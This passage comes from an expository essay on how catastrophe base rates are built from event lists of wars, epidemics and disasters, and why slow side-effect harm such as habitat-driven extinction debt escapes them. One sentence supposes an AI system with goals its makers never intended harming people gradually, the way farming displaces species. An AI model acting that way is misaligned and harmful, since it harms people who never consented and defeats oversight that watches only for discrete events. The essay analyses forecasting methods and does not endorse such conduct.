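# Gradual side-effect harm and the limits of event-based catastrophe statistics

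## How catastrophe base rates are built from lists of events

A base rate is how often something has happened in the past, which forecasters use as a first estimate of how often it will happen in future. For common harms such as house fires, insurers can count past cases. The worst catastrophes are too rare for that, and one of them, human extinction, has never happened. Forecasters therefore collect smaller disasters of the same kind, measure how quickly they become rarer as the death toll rises, and extend the pattern beyond the largest toll on record. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, pioneered this work on wars in the middle of the twentieth century. Later researchers have found similar patterns in earthquakes, floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks.

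Event-based statistics are estimates of catastrophe risk based on how often events occur and how their tolls are distributed. An event is a harm with a start, an end and a countable toll, recorded as one line in a dataset. Its severity is its size, measured in deaths or as a share of the population. To produce an estimate, a forecaster lists the events above some minimum toll, estimates how often new ones occur, and fits a curve to the severities of the largest.

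### Listing the events and timing them

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, from the Correlates of War project, the standard academic record of wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) lists 565 armed conflicts since the first century that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. Cirillo and Taleb set a high minimum because historians rarely overlook a very bloody war, while a small one in the fifth century may have left no trace. Every such list also needs rules for what counts as one event, and these rules affect the statistics more than they appear to.

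Both works model the timing of events as a Poisson process, in which the chance of a new event per unit of time is constant, however long ago the last one happened. If events arrive at a rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). The wars in Clauset's data began on average 1.91 years apart, which makes the chance of a new war in any one year about 41 per cent. The rate of severe events is the overall rate multiplied by the share of events that exceed a given severity.

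Severe events are rare and very irregularly spaced. In Cirillo and Taleb's list, conflicts with at least 500,000 deaths are 24 years apart on average. For conflicts with at least 5 million deaths, the average gap is 93 years, with a typical deviation from that average of 114 years. Seventy quiet years are therefore poor evidence that the danger has passed. Clauset tested whether the "long peace" since 1945 reflects a real change. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, and found 19 from 1823 to 1939 but only 5 from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated histories in which the process that generates wars never changes, and 62 per cent of them contained a stretch at least that quiet. He estimated that the peace would have to last about another century to count as statistical proof of a change. He notes that this is partly because the sample is small, so the result is better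 read as a failure to detect a change than as proof that nothing changed.

### Fitting the tail

The third step matters most for extreme forecasts. Researchers usually try a power law for the upper end, or tail, of the severities, and they write it in two ways. The density form, p(x) ∝ x^(−a), describes how likely a toll of about size x is, where a is the density exponent. The exceedance form, P(X > x) ∝ x^(−alpha), describes how likely a toll larger than x is, where alpha is the exceedance exponent. Adding up the density over all tolls larger than x gives the exceedance form and lowers the exponent by one, so a = alpha + 1.

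Some published figures are density exponents and others are exceedance exponents, often under the same Greek letter. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, use alpha for the density exponent. Cirillo and Taleb use it for the exceedance exponent, and mostly report its reciprocal, the "shape". A reported value of 1.5 therefore means an exceedance exponent of 0.5 if it is a density exponent, but 0.67 if it is a shape.

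If the exceedance exponent is 0.6, which lies in the range that researchers find for wars and epidemics, an event above some size has a 10 to the minus 0.6, or about 25 per cent, chance of also being above ten times that size. The chance is 6 per cent for a hundred times the size and 1.6 per cent for a thousand times. A reader who mistook the density exponent, 1.6, for the exceedance exponent would get 0.0016 per cent for a thousand times the size, which is too low by a factor of a thousand.

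The 25 per cent holds at every scale, which lets a forecaster make inferences about events larger than any yet seen. If a quarter of the wars that pass 10,000 deaths also pass 100,000, then under a power law a quarter of those that pass 10 million will pass 100 million. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* states the assumption that there is no fundamental statistical difference between rare catastrophic wars and more common lesser ones. For thin-tailed quantities, the proportion falls as the scale increases. If tolls followed an exponential curve with an average of 10,000 deaths, only about one in 8,000 of the events above 10,000 would pass 100,000, and an event above 1 million would be practically impossible.

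Estimating the exponent takes little data. The forecaster divides each toll by the threshold, takes logarithms and averages them, and the exceedance exponent is one over that average. Its standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. Clauset found that the power law fits his wars only above 7,061 battle deaths. The 51 wars above that threshold gave a density exponent of 1.53, plus or minus 0.07. The formula gives an exponent for any list of numbers, whether or not they follow a power law, so Clauset, Shalizi and Newman also test whether the data could plausibly have come from the fitted curve and compare that curve with rival curves. The wars pass the test comfortably, but the comparison causes problems.

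Cirillo and Taleb reach the tail by a more general route, which statisticians call peaks over a threshold. They choose a high threshold, set aside everything below it, and study only the excess, the amount by which each remaining toll passes it. A theorem of extreme value theory justifies this. For a large class of distributions, whatever they look like lower down, the excesses over a high enough threshold come close to a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. In that family the chance that an excess is larger than w is

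(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape, sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with exceedance exponent 1/ξ. When it is zero, the tail is exponential. When it is negative, the curve stops dead at a maximum toll. The attraction is that the data, in principle, settle which of these holds. Raising the threshold further should leave ξ as it was, and that gives the forecaster a way of telling whether the threshold was high enough.

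Cirillo and Taleb also applied this to disease in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), using a list of 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The results, put on a comparable basis, are as follows.

| Source | Events in the tail | Published number | Exceedance exponent (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset, interstate wars | 51 above 7,061 battle deaths | density exponent 1.53 | 0.53 |
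| Cirillo and Taleb, armed conflicts | 331 above 25,000 deaths | shape 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Cirillo and Taleb, epidemics | 25 above 200,000 deaths | shape 1.62 | 0.62 |

Over a thousandfold increase in severity, the small difference between 0.53 and 0.67 lowers the chance from 2.6 per cent to 1 per cent. The epidemic figure is even less certain, because its shape parameter has a standard error of 0.52.

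All three exponents are below 1, and a power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite average. However long the list grows, an event large enough to raise its average again will eventually occur. Real tolls can't follow such a power law indefinitely, because no war or plague can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb account for this limit by transforming the tolls so that ordinary ones barely change, while a toll equal to the world population becomes infinite. They fit the tail to the transformed tolls and then convert back. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, with tolls scaled up to today's population, this gives an average of 37 million deaths, compared with 18 million from averaging the list directly. The fitted average is higher because it allows for conflicts larger than any so far.

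To test how far bad records could mislead them, they also deleted up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random and repeated this 100,000 times. The shape stayed above 1 in more than 99 per cent of the trials. This is good evidence that the finding holds up when conflicts are missing from the record by chance, but the test doesn't cover a kind of harm that the list leaves out by design.

### From past wars to extinction

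We can use Clauset's fit to calculate a forecast by hand. Of his 95 wars, 54 per cent passed the threshold of 7,061 battle deaths. The Second World War, with 16.6 million, was about 2,360 times larger than that threshold. Under the fit, the share of wars above the threshold that grow at least that large is 2,360 to the power of minus 0.53, or 1.6 per cent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a chance of roughly 0.9 per cent that any given war grows so large. About 52 wars begin in a century at the historical rate, so the chance of at least one on that scale in a century is 37 per cent. Clauset's own simulations gave 43 per cent.

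The political scientist Bear Braumoeller extrapolated much further in his book *Only the Dead*. On his estimates, a war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as bad as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. The same calculation with Clauset's exponent gives nearly the same answers, about 1 in 165 and 3 in 10,000, so the figures do not depend on some peculiarity of Braumoeller's fit. If a war breaks out every two years, the chance of at least one such war over 78 years is about 18 per cent for the first kind and 1.2 per cent for the second.

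Other curves can fit the same wars. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman found no reason in the data to prefer a power law to a log-normal curve, which looks much like a power law over a limited range and then bends downwards. The choice hardly matters within the range of the data, but beyond it the two curves give increasingly different estimates. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) fits both curves to Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics and gives the parameters. For an epidemic that kills more than 33,000 people, the fitted power law implies a 2.9 per cent chance that deaths exceed a billion, and the log-normal implies 0.4 per cent. At 8 billion deaths the figures are 1.4 per cent and 0.06 per cent, so the disagreement grows from about sevenfold to more than twentyfold, and there are no further data to decide between the curves.

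For wars, the estimates can differ far more. In refits of the worst years in the Correlates of War record, with deaths measured as a share of world population, a plain power law gives a chance of extinction by war of about 0.012 per cent a year. A generalized Pareto curve, fitted to the same years on a logarithmic scale, gives exactly zero because its upper limit is below the whole population. Both curves fit the observed deaths about equally well.

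Those who favour the lower figures point out that the true curve must bend somewhere before it reaches the whole population, which is correct but does not show where. They also note that the largest observed wars already seem to fall below the straight line, but this is weak evidence, because the top of the list holds only a handful of events and a genuine power law will often appear to bend there by chance. Locating the bend requires understanding what makes wars grow, and *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer. It treats each year's deaths as the previous year's multiplied by an escalation factor, and finds that a tenfold or even hundredfold jump is about as likely as a fall of the same proportion. Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, which limits their size, while wars between states show a persistent risk of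 further escalation. This provides a mechanism for the long tail up to the size of the Second World War, but a war that killed 8 billion would be some 480 times larger, and the record contains no evidence on whether the mechanism would survive the collapse of the states doing the fighting. Even a toll of 8 billion would not necessarily mean extinction if the killing took a century, since people go on having children in wartime, and world population grew by nearly 5 per cent between 1939 and 1945.

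There is also a dispute about how to combine curves that give different estimates. Suppose ten curves fit equally well, and one gives a yearly risk of 1 in 8,000 while the other nine give practically nothing. The mean is 1 in 80,000, and the median is practically nothing. If exactly one of the curves is true, the right estimate under probability theory is the mean, weighted by how credible each curve is. Defenders of the median reply that nobody knows the weights, and that one badly chosen curve should not determine the answer. The mean seems the better rule, but the result then depends on the weights, and a few dozen large wars are too few to estimate them. Braumoeller's 1 in 200 deserves some trust because it is a modest step beyond the data, but his 3 in 10,000 is mostly a consequence of assuming that the line stays straight.

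Both the high and the low estimates start from a list of events. When people turn a forest into farmland, the animals that lived there dwindle over decades as a side effect, so there is no dated toll to fit a curve to. The problem is how much forecasters can learn from event-based statistics about harm that builds up gradually, and what they should use instead if an AI system with goals its makers never intended were to harm people in the same way.

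## Harm as a gradual side effect, with habitat loss as the model case

A farmer who clears a forest wants the land and gains nothing from the loss of the birds that lived there. That loss is side-effect harm, meaning harm that comes from pursuing another goal and is not itself sought. Such harm is usually also gradual, meaning that the total keeps growing as the observation window (the period over which it is counted) gets longer, and no short period contains most of it. Side-effect harm and gradual harm affect catastrophe statistics differently, and a harm can be either, both or neither, but the two occur together so often that they are easy to confuse.

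### Intent and speed

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Sought | An attack, such as the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 | A siege, such as that of Leningrad from 1941 to 1944, or extermination by policy, such as the bounties that Tasmania's government paid for dead thylacines from 1888 to 1909 |
| Not sought | An industrial accident, such as the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 | Habitat loss, such as the conversion of forest to farmland |

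A lack of intent does not by itself keep a harm out of catastrophe statistics. Nobody wanted the Bhopal leak, which killed thousands of people, many of them within days, and lists of industrial disasters include it with a date, a place and an estimated toll. Lists of human catastrophes also include many famines and epidemics that nobody set out to cause. A forecaster can fit a curve to accidents as easily as to battles.

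Slowness is the greater obstacle. The clearing of a forest region has thousands of small beginnings and often no end, so a compiler cannot list it as one event. Intent still matters indirectly, because it can give slow harm a clear start and end. The siege of Leningrad lasted more than two years, but one army began it and another broke it, so historians can date it and attribute deaths from starvation to it. Tasmania's bounty scheme likewise had a first payment, a last payment and a tally of carcasses. People who set out to do harm over many years tend to leave orders and accounts that identify it as a single undertaking, whereas slow harm that nobody seeks leaves no such records.

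The speed of the harm matters here, and it can differ greatly from the speed of its cause. A crew can clear a hectare in days, while the species that depended on it can take centuries to die out. A slow cause can also lead to fast harm, as when people take a little more land each year until a species that had coped so far can no longer recover.

### How habitat loss removes species

Larger areas hold more species, and ecologists commonly describe the pattern with the species-area relation,

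S = cA^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, c is a constant for the region and type of organism, and z sets how quickly the number of species rises with area. When habitat shrinks, c cancels out, and the share of species that eventually remains is the remaining share of the area raised to the power z. With z = 0.25, a conventional value, keeping 10 per cent of the habitat keeps 0.1^0.25, or 56 per cent, of the species. Losing 90 per cent of the habitat therefore commits about 44 per cent of species to extinction. The early losses are cheap by comparison, since destroying the first half of the habitat costs only 16 per cent of the species.

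These percentages depend heavily on z. *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups* (Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues, 2016) uses a z of 0.15 in an example for mainland habitats. At that value, a 90 per cent loss of habitat removes 29 per cent of species instead of 44 per cent.

The relation also doesn't show when species die out, which has caused disputes about how to use it. The blog Southern Fried Science published a reply to a paper in *Nature* that had calculated how many species vanish as soon as people clear a forest. The reply accepted that few would be extinct "the following morning", because most also live elsewhere, but argued that the relevant number is how many eventually die out, which is much higher.

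The species-area relation does not explain why a species should die out in habitat that nobody has touched. The ecologist Richard Levins devised a simple model that does, and Amster, Robledo and Sepúlveda (2024), in *Persistence/extinction scenarios in an almost periodic metapopulation with competition and habitat destruction*, set out its later versions. It divides a landscape into patches, each of which either holds a local population of the species or is empty. Local populations die out from time to time, and migrants from other patches found new ones. If people have destroyed a fraction D of the patches, the occupied fraction p changes at the rate

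dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − ep

Here c is the colonisation rate, unrelated to the c in the species-area relation, and e is the rate at which local populations die out. The first term is the gain from migrants, which leave every occupied patch but succeed only if they reach a patch that is intact and empty. The fraction of such patches is 1 − D − p. The second term is the loss from local populations dying out. Gain and loss balance when p = 1 − D − e/c, so the species persists only if D is less than 1 − e/c.

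If e/c is 0.3, the species occupies 70 per cent of the patches in an untouched landscape. At D = 0.5 it settles at 20 per cent. At D = 0.7 it goes extinct, although 30 per cent of its habitat remains undamaged. The remaining patches are too few for new populations to replace the ones that die out.

In the model, the occupied fraction falls in a straight line as D rises, without a sudden drop. However, the species' long-term fate changes sharply at D = 0.7. It would survive indefinitely in 1 per cent of patches at D = 0.69, but it cannot survive in any at D = 0.7.

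Numbers also drop suddenly when the model includes an Allee effect, the tendency of many organisms to reproduce less successfully when they are rare. Widely scattered plants, for example, may fail to pollinate each other. *Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration* (Meyer 2018) adds this effect to the model. In her main example, the species occupies 52 per cent of an untouched landscape and still occupies 20 per cent when a fifth of the habitat has gone, but any further destruction eventually drives it extinct.

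The outcome also takes a long time. Suppose local populations die out at a rate of 3 per cent a year, c is 10 per cent a year, and people destroy 70 per cent of the patches at once, occupied and empty alike. The survivors then hold 21 per cent of the original patches. The number of occupied patches takes 48 years to halve, and after a century about a third of them remain. The decline is slowest close to the threshold and faster with more destruction. *From habitat decline to collapse* (2024) derives the same result from a model that includes the layout of the habitat. In that model, a doomed population near the threshold can decline arbitrarily slowly, so it looks stable over a short period.

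### Births that do not happen

In the equation, D appears only in the gain term. Meyer reads p as the fraction of sites occupied by individual plants or animals, so the gain term represents births and e is the ordinary death rate. On this reading, habitat loss reduces births but leaves the survivors' death rate unchanged. In the example above, 3 per cent of individuals died each year before the clearing, and as many were born. Just after the clearing, deaths were still 3 per cent, but births had fallen to 0.9 per cent because most offspring had nowhere to settle.

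An observer who recorded every death in the remaining forest would find nothing unusual. The yearly number of deaths would even fall as the population shrank. The population is disappearing through births that do not happen, which a list of deaths leaves out. To measure these missing births, a researcher has to compare the population with the one that would have existed without the clearing.

The equation describes only the survivors, so it understates the deaths. Clearing also kills animals outright, and those that escape may starve in forest that is already full. The balance between extra deaths and missing births depends on the species and how the land is cleared. Missing births matter most for long-lived organisms. ConservationBytes' *Classics* (2008) uses "the living dead" in discussing long-lived species that habitat loss has cut off from others of their kind and that may take generations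 to die off. A tree whose seedlings can no longer establish themselves may live for centuries, but its species is at risk long before the tree dies.

### Extinction debt

Tilman, May and colleagues (1994) named this delay in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*. An extinction debt consists of the living species that past habitat loss has already doomed. They extended the Levins model to many species that compete for the same patches, and assumed that the strongest competitors are the slowest to colonise new ones. A species is lost when D, the fraction of habitat destroyed, reaches 1 − e/c, where e is its local extinction rate and c is its colonisation rate. If all species have the same e, the one with the lowest c is lost first. With e at 3 per cent a year, a dominant species with c at 5 per cent is lost once people destroy 40 per cent of the habitat. A weak competitor with c at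 30 per cent can last until 90 per cent has gone, provided the stronger species have already disappeared. The dominant species may still be abundant in the remaining fragments when its extinction becomes inevitable. Tilman told Down To Earth, in *Doomed to extinction* (1994), that the destruction already done had incurred "a massive 'extinction debt'".

The order of extinction is less certain than the delay. It depends on the assumed trade-off between competing and colonising, and on treating the landscape as one uniform habitat. Most species live in several habitats and may compete well in one and badly in another. The delay does not depend on these assumptions, since it also appears in models built on quite different ones.

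Field researchers look for an extinction debt by checking whether a place holds more species than its present habitat can support. The canton of Zürich has lost 90 per cent of its wetlands in 150 years, the same proportion as in the species-area example. In *Evidence for a possible extinction debt in Swiss wetland specialist plants*, Jamin, Peintinger and colleagues (2020) derived a species-area relation from wetlands that had kept most of their area and used it to predict how many species the shrunken ones should hold. They found evidence of a possible debt among plants that specialise in wetlands.

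Another method is to test whether past or present habitat maps better explain where species live today. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* applies this method to 147 fragments of European grassland. Past landscapes explained the present number of long-lived specialist plant species better than current landscapes did, which suggests an extinction debt. Short-lived butterflies showed no sign of such a debt over about 40 years. They may already have suffered their losses, in which case the same habitat destruction harmed them faster than it harmed the plants.

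Estimates of how long an extinction debt lasts therefore range from a few years to thousands. Halley and colleagues used 385 observations from 43 studies of mammals, birds, reptiles, invertebrates and plants to estimate the half-life of a debt, the time until half of the expected extinctions have happened. They found that it increases with the size of the fragment. For birds in a fragment of 10 square kilometres, the first extinction comes within 10 years and the half-life is 351 years. In a fragment of 1,000 square kilometres, the first extinction takes 32 years, and their scaling rule implies a half-life of roughly 2,500 years.

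They also found that losses are quick at first and then slow down, with extinctions spread over a very wide range of time scales, rather than following the steady exponential decay that a single half-life would suggest. Studies covering ten, a hundred and a thousand years would each find a different total.

The general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Where a study did not report how many species a fragment held at the start, Halley and colleagues estimated the number by counting the species still present in at least one of the fragments, which leaves out any that had vanished from all of them. The data for invertebrates were also poor.

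All these estimates assume that people destroy the habitat quickly and then stop. Halley and Pimm (2023), in *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities*, compare this with a slow decline, which is closer to what is happening across whole continents. Their example is Britain's birds, with 217 species and about 130 million individuals, and they assume that every species loses 15.3 per cent of its numbers per decade. After 50 years, more than half of the individual birds would be gone. Their simulations give a loss of 1.3 species per decade, so only six or seven species, about 3 per cent, would have disappeared by then. Extinctions speed up later, and species continue to disappear even if the decline stops after 200 years.

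Halley and Pimm rightly call this part of their work speculative. The rate of decline comes from an estimate for 1969 to 1988, and no real decline affects every species equally. However, the result does not depend on the exact rate. Most species have many individuals to lose before they are in danger, so a count of extinctions stays low while the population collapses. In Britain the count is even misleading about the direction of change, because conservationists have reintroduced more bird species since 2000 than the country has lost.

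Restoring habitat soon enough can sometimes reverse an extinction debt. In Meyer's example, people destroy a quarter of the habitat, slightly above the threshold the species can survive, and later restore it until only a tenth is missing. The species recovers if the restoration happens within 122 units of time, or about twelve average lifetimes. After that, the same restoration fails, even though the species still occupies almost a tenth of all sites. The time available for restoration is longest when the destruction only slightly exceeds the threshold, which is also when the decline is hardest to notice.

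### What threatens species, and where the model case is impure

The International Union for Conservation of Nature grades species on its Red List, from "least concern" to "extinct". Hoffmann, Hilton-Taylor and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Conservation on the Status of the World's Vertebrates*, tracked how the grades of birds, mammals and amphibians changed over periods between 1980 and 2008, and identified the main threat behind each deterioration. In a rough grouping of their figures, habitat destruction was the main threat for about 360 of the species whose status got worse, invasive species for 250, overhunting and overfishing for 130, and environmental causes such as pollution and climate change for 40. Because the data end in 2008, climate change may well account for a larger share now.

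On these figures, habitat destruction is the largest cause, accounting for a little under half of the total. It has also been harder to reverse than some other causes. Among birds and mammals, two species improved through the control of invasive species for every five that deteriorated because of them, while fewer than one improved for every ten that deteriorated because of agricultural expansion. Hoffmann and colleagues point to gaps in the network of protected areas as one reason. Another likely reason is that people can remove cats from an island without giving up much, whereas they want to continue the farming that displaces a species.

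Hoffmann and colleagues note that even their Red List index does not register declines too slow to move a species from one category to another. The index for birds fell by only 0.49 per cent between 1988 and 2008, while measures of vertebrate population size fell by 30 per cent between 1970 and 2007.

Many of the other deteriorations do not fit the model of gradual displacement. Invasive species account for 208 of the amphibian cases, largely because of a fungal disease that spread quickly and killed its hosts directly. In Asia, a drug that farmers gave to livestock poisoned the vultures that fed on the carcasses, and some species declined by more than 99 per cent in two decades. The poisoning was purely a side effect, but it was fast and killed a great many birds.

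Hunting is the most important exception. Most of the large mammals of the Americas and Australia died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Hunting by newly arrived humans was probably the main cause in many places, with climate change contributing. The hunters meant to kill each animal but had no reason to want the species gone, so the extinctions were a side effect. Hunting reduced populations mainly by killing animals rather than by preventing births, although extinction could still take many generations. Past extinctions therefore show that one species can destroy others without intending to, but only some of them are evidence about displacement, in which the surviving animals no longer have the room to replace themselves.

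## What counts as one event

The compiler of a catastrophe list has to decide when each harm began, when it ended and which deaths belong to it before anyone can fit a curve to the data. The answers are fairly clear for an earthquake, but much more open to dispute for a famine that follows a war or a system of forced labour that kills people for generations. Depending on the compiler's rule, the same deaths can appear as one entry, as several or not at all, and the choice of rule matters most for slow harm.

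### A ten-year limit

Steinhardt (2023), in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, examined how often catastrophes have struck humanity as a whole. He combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour, and divided each event's deaths by the world population when it began. He left out technological disasters because their tolls were much smaller, and genocides because many happened during wars whose tolls already include them. He made a broad list of events that killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity, and a strict list of those that killed at least 1 per cent and lasted less than ten years.

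| Type of event | Broad list | Strict list |
|---|---|---|
| Wars | 33 | 5 |
| Famines | 28 | 8 |
| Epidemics | 15 | 4 |
| Forced labour | 6 | 0 |
| Natural disasters | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 17 |

No cases of forced labour remain on the strict list. The list applies two conditions at once, so the totals do not show which condition removed each of the six cases. However, the ten-year limit alone excludes the longest, the Atlantic slave trade, which lasted more than three centuries. The limit also excludes some wars. The Taiping Rebellion in China is usually dated from 1850 to 1864, which is four years over the limit, although common estimates of its toll, 20 million or more, exceed 1 per cent of the people then alive.

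Eleven of the 17 strict catastrophes began after 1500, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Steinhardt observed that a catastrophe's probability is roughly inversely proportional to its severity, so one that kills 10 per cent of humanity is a tenth as likely, at 0.2 per cent a year. The chance over 25 years is about 5 per cent.

The second rate is much less certain than the first. Steinhardt's pattern corresponds to an exceedance exponent of 1, and with 17 events the standard error is about 0.24. An exponent of 0.6, close to the published figures for wars and epidemics, is within two standard errors. It would raise the rate for a 10 per cent toll to 0.5 per cent a year and the chance of one within 25 years to about 12 per cent. The pattern also fits smaller events poorly. It predicts a toll of at least 0.1 per cent every five years, but the record has one about every twelve years. Steinhardt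 suggests that smaller events are missing from the record, or that the true curve is log-normal.

Missing records probably also explain part of the trend over time. The number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Since about 1960 there have been very few. Steinhardt counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second half. This is encouraging for wars and famines, but it is not evidence about whether harms that last longer than ten years have also become rarer.

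Steinhardt used the 5 per cent as the starting point for a forecast about AI, which he expected to add another 10 percentage points over the same 25 years. He acknowledged some slow harm by listing political repression, such as forced labour, among the historical drivers of catastrophe, but the 2 per cent and 0.2 per cent rates include none of that harm.

He also describes the strict rule in two ways that are not equivalent. In his introduction, a catastrophe is an event that kills 1 per cent of humanity within a decade, but when building the dataset he required the whole event to last less than a decade. A forty-year famine that killed 1 per cent of humanity in each decade would satisfy the first version but not the second, because the first limits the period for counting deaths, while the second limits how long the harm may last.

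Events can be as hard to separate by cause as by time. The Taiping Rebellion appears twice in Steinhardt's broad list, as a war and as a famine, because hunger and unrest set it off and many of its victims died of famine and disease. Disease also caused most of the deaths in the European colonisation of the Americas. A compiler could record the colonisation as one catastrophe, several separate epidemics, or a series of wars with modest death tolls.

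### Conflicts that exist because historians named them

Cirillo and Taleb faced the same difficulty in their list of 565 armed conflicts. They define an armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which at least one side is a state and the fighting kills at least 25 people. As exceptions, they also included the bloodiest dictatorships, such as Stalin's and Mao's, to match earlier lists of this kind. Their list therefore includes some killing by policy, but only if historians already treat it as comparable to a war.

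They warn against counting "named" conflicts, which historians put together from separate episodes, as single events. "The Mongol invasions" covers all the fighting connected with the growth of the Mongol empire in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and "the Hundred Years' War" covers fighting from 1337 to 1453. Entering either as one event produces an enormous war that may never have existed as a single war. Because such labels are more common for antiquity and the Middle Ages, they also make the distant past look more violent than it was. The two world wars also consisted of many battles in places far apart, but these followed one another within a few years, without long gaps.

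Cirillo and Taleb's remedy is to cut any conflict longer than 25 years into shorter ones. They admit that the length is arbitrary and ask why it should not be 17 years. They also apply the limit loosely in their own example, dividing an 80-year conflict into three parts when a strict maximum of 25 years would require four.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, argues against treating more than a century of Mongol campaigns as one war, because that would be like treating everything from the Franco-Prussian War to the Second World War as "German wars". Historians count between 12 and 55 conflicts in the Mongol campaigns, and they tend to divide a region's wars more finely the better they know the region. Taleb reports that combining or separating these conflicts does not change his conclusions.

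The Three Kingdoms wars in China show how dividing a long conflict into separate events could change which one ranks as the deadliest relative to world population. Cirillo and Taleb put the toll at 38 million out of a world population of 202 million, or 19 per cent, the largest share killed by any conflict on their list. Their data table dates the wars from 220 to 280, but elsewhere they give the starting year as 184, so this single entry covers at least 60 years.

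Suppose the deaths fell evenly over those 60 years. Counted as a single event, the wars killed 19 per cent of humanity. With a 25-year maximum, they become three events of about 6 per cent each. They are excluded from the strict list under Steinhardt's requirement that an event last less than ten years. But if a compiler first divided them into periods just short of a decade, they would count as at least six strict catastrophes of about 3 per cent each, which is more than the number of wars now on that list.

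By contrast, replacing the single entry with three smaller ones among the 331 conflicts above 25,000 deaths would lower the exceedance exponent only from 0.67 to about 0.66, by the simple averaging formula. Taleb's report that his conclusions hold when events are rebundled is therefore believable. However, the rate of large events and the size of the largest one, which matter just as much to a forecaster, depend on how events are divided.

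The tolls of such old conflicts are also less reliable as counts of deaths than they appear. Cirillo and Taleb warn that the figure for China's An Lushan rebellion of 755 to 763, usually given as 13 million, could be ten times too high. Historians long inferred it from a fall in the tax census, and part of that fall may reflect a shortage of surveyors and tax collectors after the rebellion. A toll calculated from two censuses would also include children who were never born. Tolls for ancient wars may therefore include a kind of loss that lists of modern events leave out.

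### Disasters without a starting date

Modern disaster records avoid many of these problems, but their rules are even less suited to slow harm. The Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT) is the most widely used free source of disaster data. The University of Louvain in Belgium has run it since 1988, and it holds more than 26,000 disasters since 1900. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, a disaster qualifies if at least ten people died or went missing, if at least 100 were injured, made homeless or otherwise affected, or if it led to an emergency declaration or a call for international help. For older disasters without figures, a description such as "the worst in the country's history" may be enough.

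These thresholds are low, and a harm that killed 1 per cent of humanity would far exceed them, but it might not meet the definition of a disaster. EM-DAT's *Data Structure and Content Description* defines a disaster as a situation or event that overwhelms local capacity, and describes it as "unforeseen and often sudden". The database excludes wars and other violence. Every entry needs a starting year, although the compilers can leave the month and day blank for a disaster that developed gradually, such as a drought.

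The database likewise defines an epidemic as an unusual increase in the cases of a disease or the arrival of a disease new to the region. A malaria outbreak can qualify, but malaria that kills the same large number of people every year cannot. Most of the million or more people who die on the world's roads each year are also left out, because they die in crashes too small to count. The database still has 2,937 country-level records of road accidents, compared with 796 of droughts, because a bus crash that kills ten people meets the threshold on its own.

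Drought is the slowest hazard in the database, and its death tolls are among the least reliable. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* acknowledges that the database misses drought deaths because its sources overlook them as indirect effects. A drought kills mainly through hunger, disease and lost income, often long after the rains have failed, and few reports attribute those deaths to it. *Disaster Data’s Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*, an outside critique from In Development, also points to the threshold, since a drought that killed nine people would normally be missing unless it led to an emergency declaration or an appeal for aid. This gap seems smaller, because lowering the threshold would add small droughts but not the uncounted deaths in large ones.

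Changes in classification have made slow harm harder to find. Since the 2000s, EM-DAT has grouped disasters by the hazard that triggered them, so most famines are now recorded as droughts, with "famine" only as a secondary label. In 2023 it removed a separate category, with 14 entries, for major famines not caused mainly by drought. This makes sense in a database of hazards, but famines caused by government policy, which can kill millions of people, no longer have their own category.

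Heat waves present a different problem because they have dates, but their victims are hard to identify. Most die of heart or lung conditions, and a doctor may never mention the heat. Researchers therefore estimate excess mortality, the number of deaths above what they would have expected without the heat. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues (2025) explain in *EM-DAT* that this is difficult in countries that do not register deaths. About a third of the 275 heat waves that EM-DAT recorded between 2000 and 2024 occurred in seven countries, including Japan, France and the United States, while many heat waves in sub-Saharan Africa went unrecorded.

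Better estimates can distort trends in a database if they cover only some years and places. Pielke, in *global and us disaster databases*, noticed that EM-DAT's figures for 2022 had changed without any announcement. Its staff told him that they had added the results of a 2023 study of excess heat deaths in Europe. Pielke objected that no comparable figures existed for earlier years or other continents, so the change could introduce a false trend. He is right about the trend, although the new figure for Europe is probably closer to the truth than the old one. If compilers count deaths against an expected level, they need to do so for every year and place, which means measuring a rate continuously instead of listing events.

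Delforge and colleagues, who run the database, acknowledge most of these limits. They add that EM-DAT has always excluded pandemics and can miss deaths from the poor sanitary conditions that follow a disaster. EM-DAT's *General Issues* notes that its sources have no common protocol for deciding when a disaster begins and ends, so two neighbouring countries may report the same heat wave with different dates and counting methods. The entry rules suit the database's original purpose, which was to help governments and aid agencies prepare for emergencies. They become a problem when someone treats the list as a record of everything that kills people on a large scale.

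### Lengthening the window

A population that shrinks by 2 per cent a year shows the effect of these rules most clearly. After n years, the share lost is 1 − 0.98^n. The table compares that loss with two wars from Cirillo and Taleb's list, as a percentage of the starting population. For simplicity, it spreads each war's deaths evenly, over 60 years for the Three Kingdoms and six for the Second World War, which killed 73 million of 2.3 billion people.

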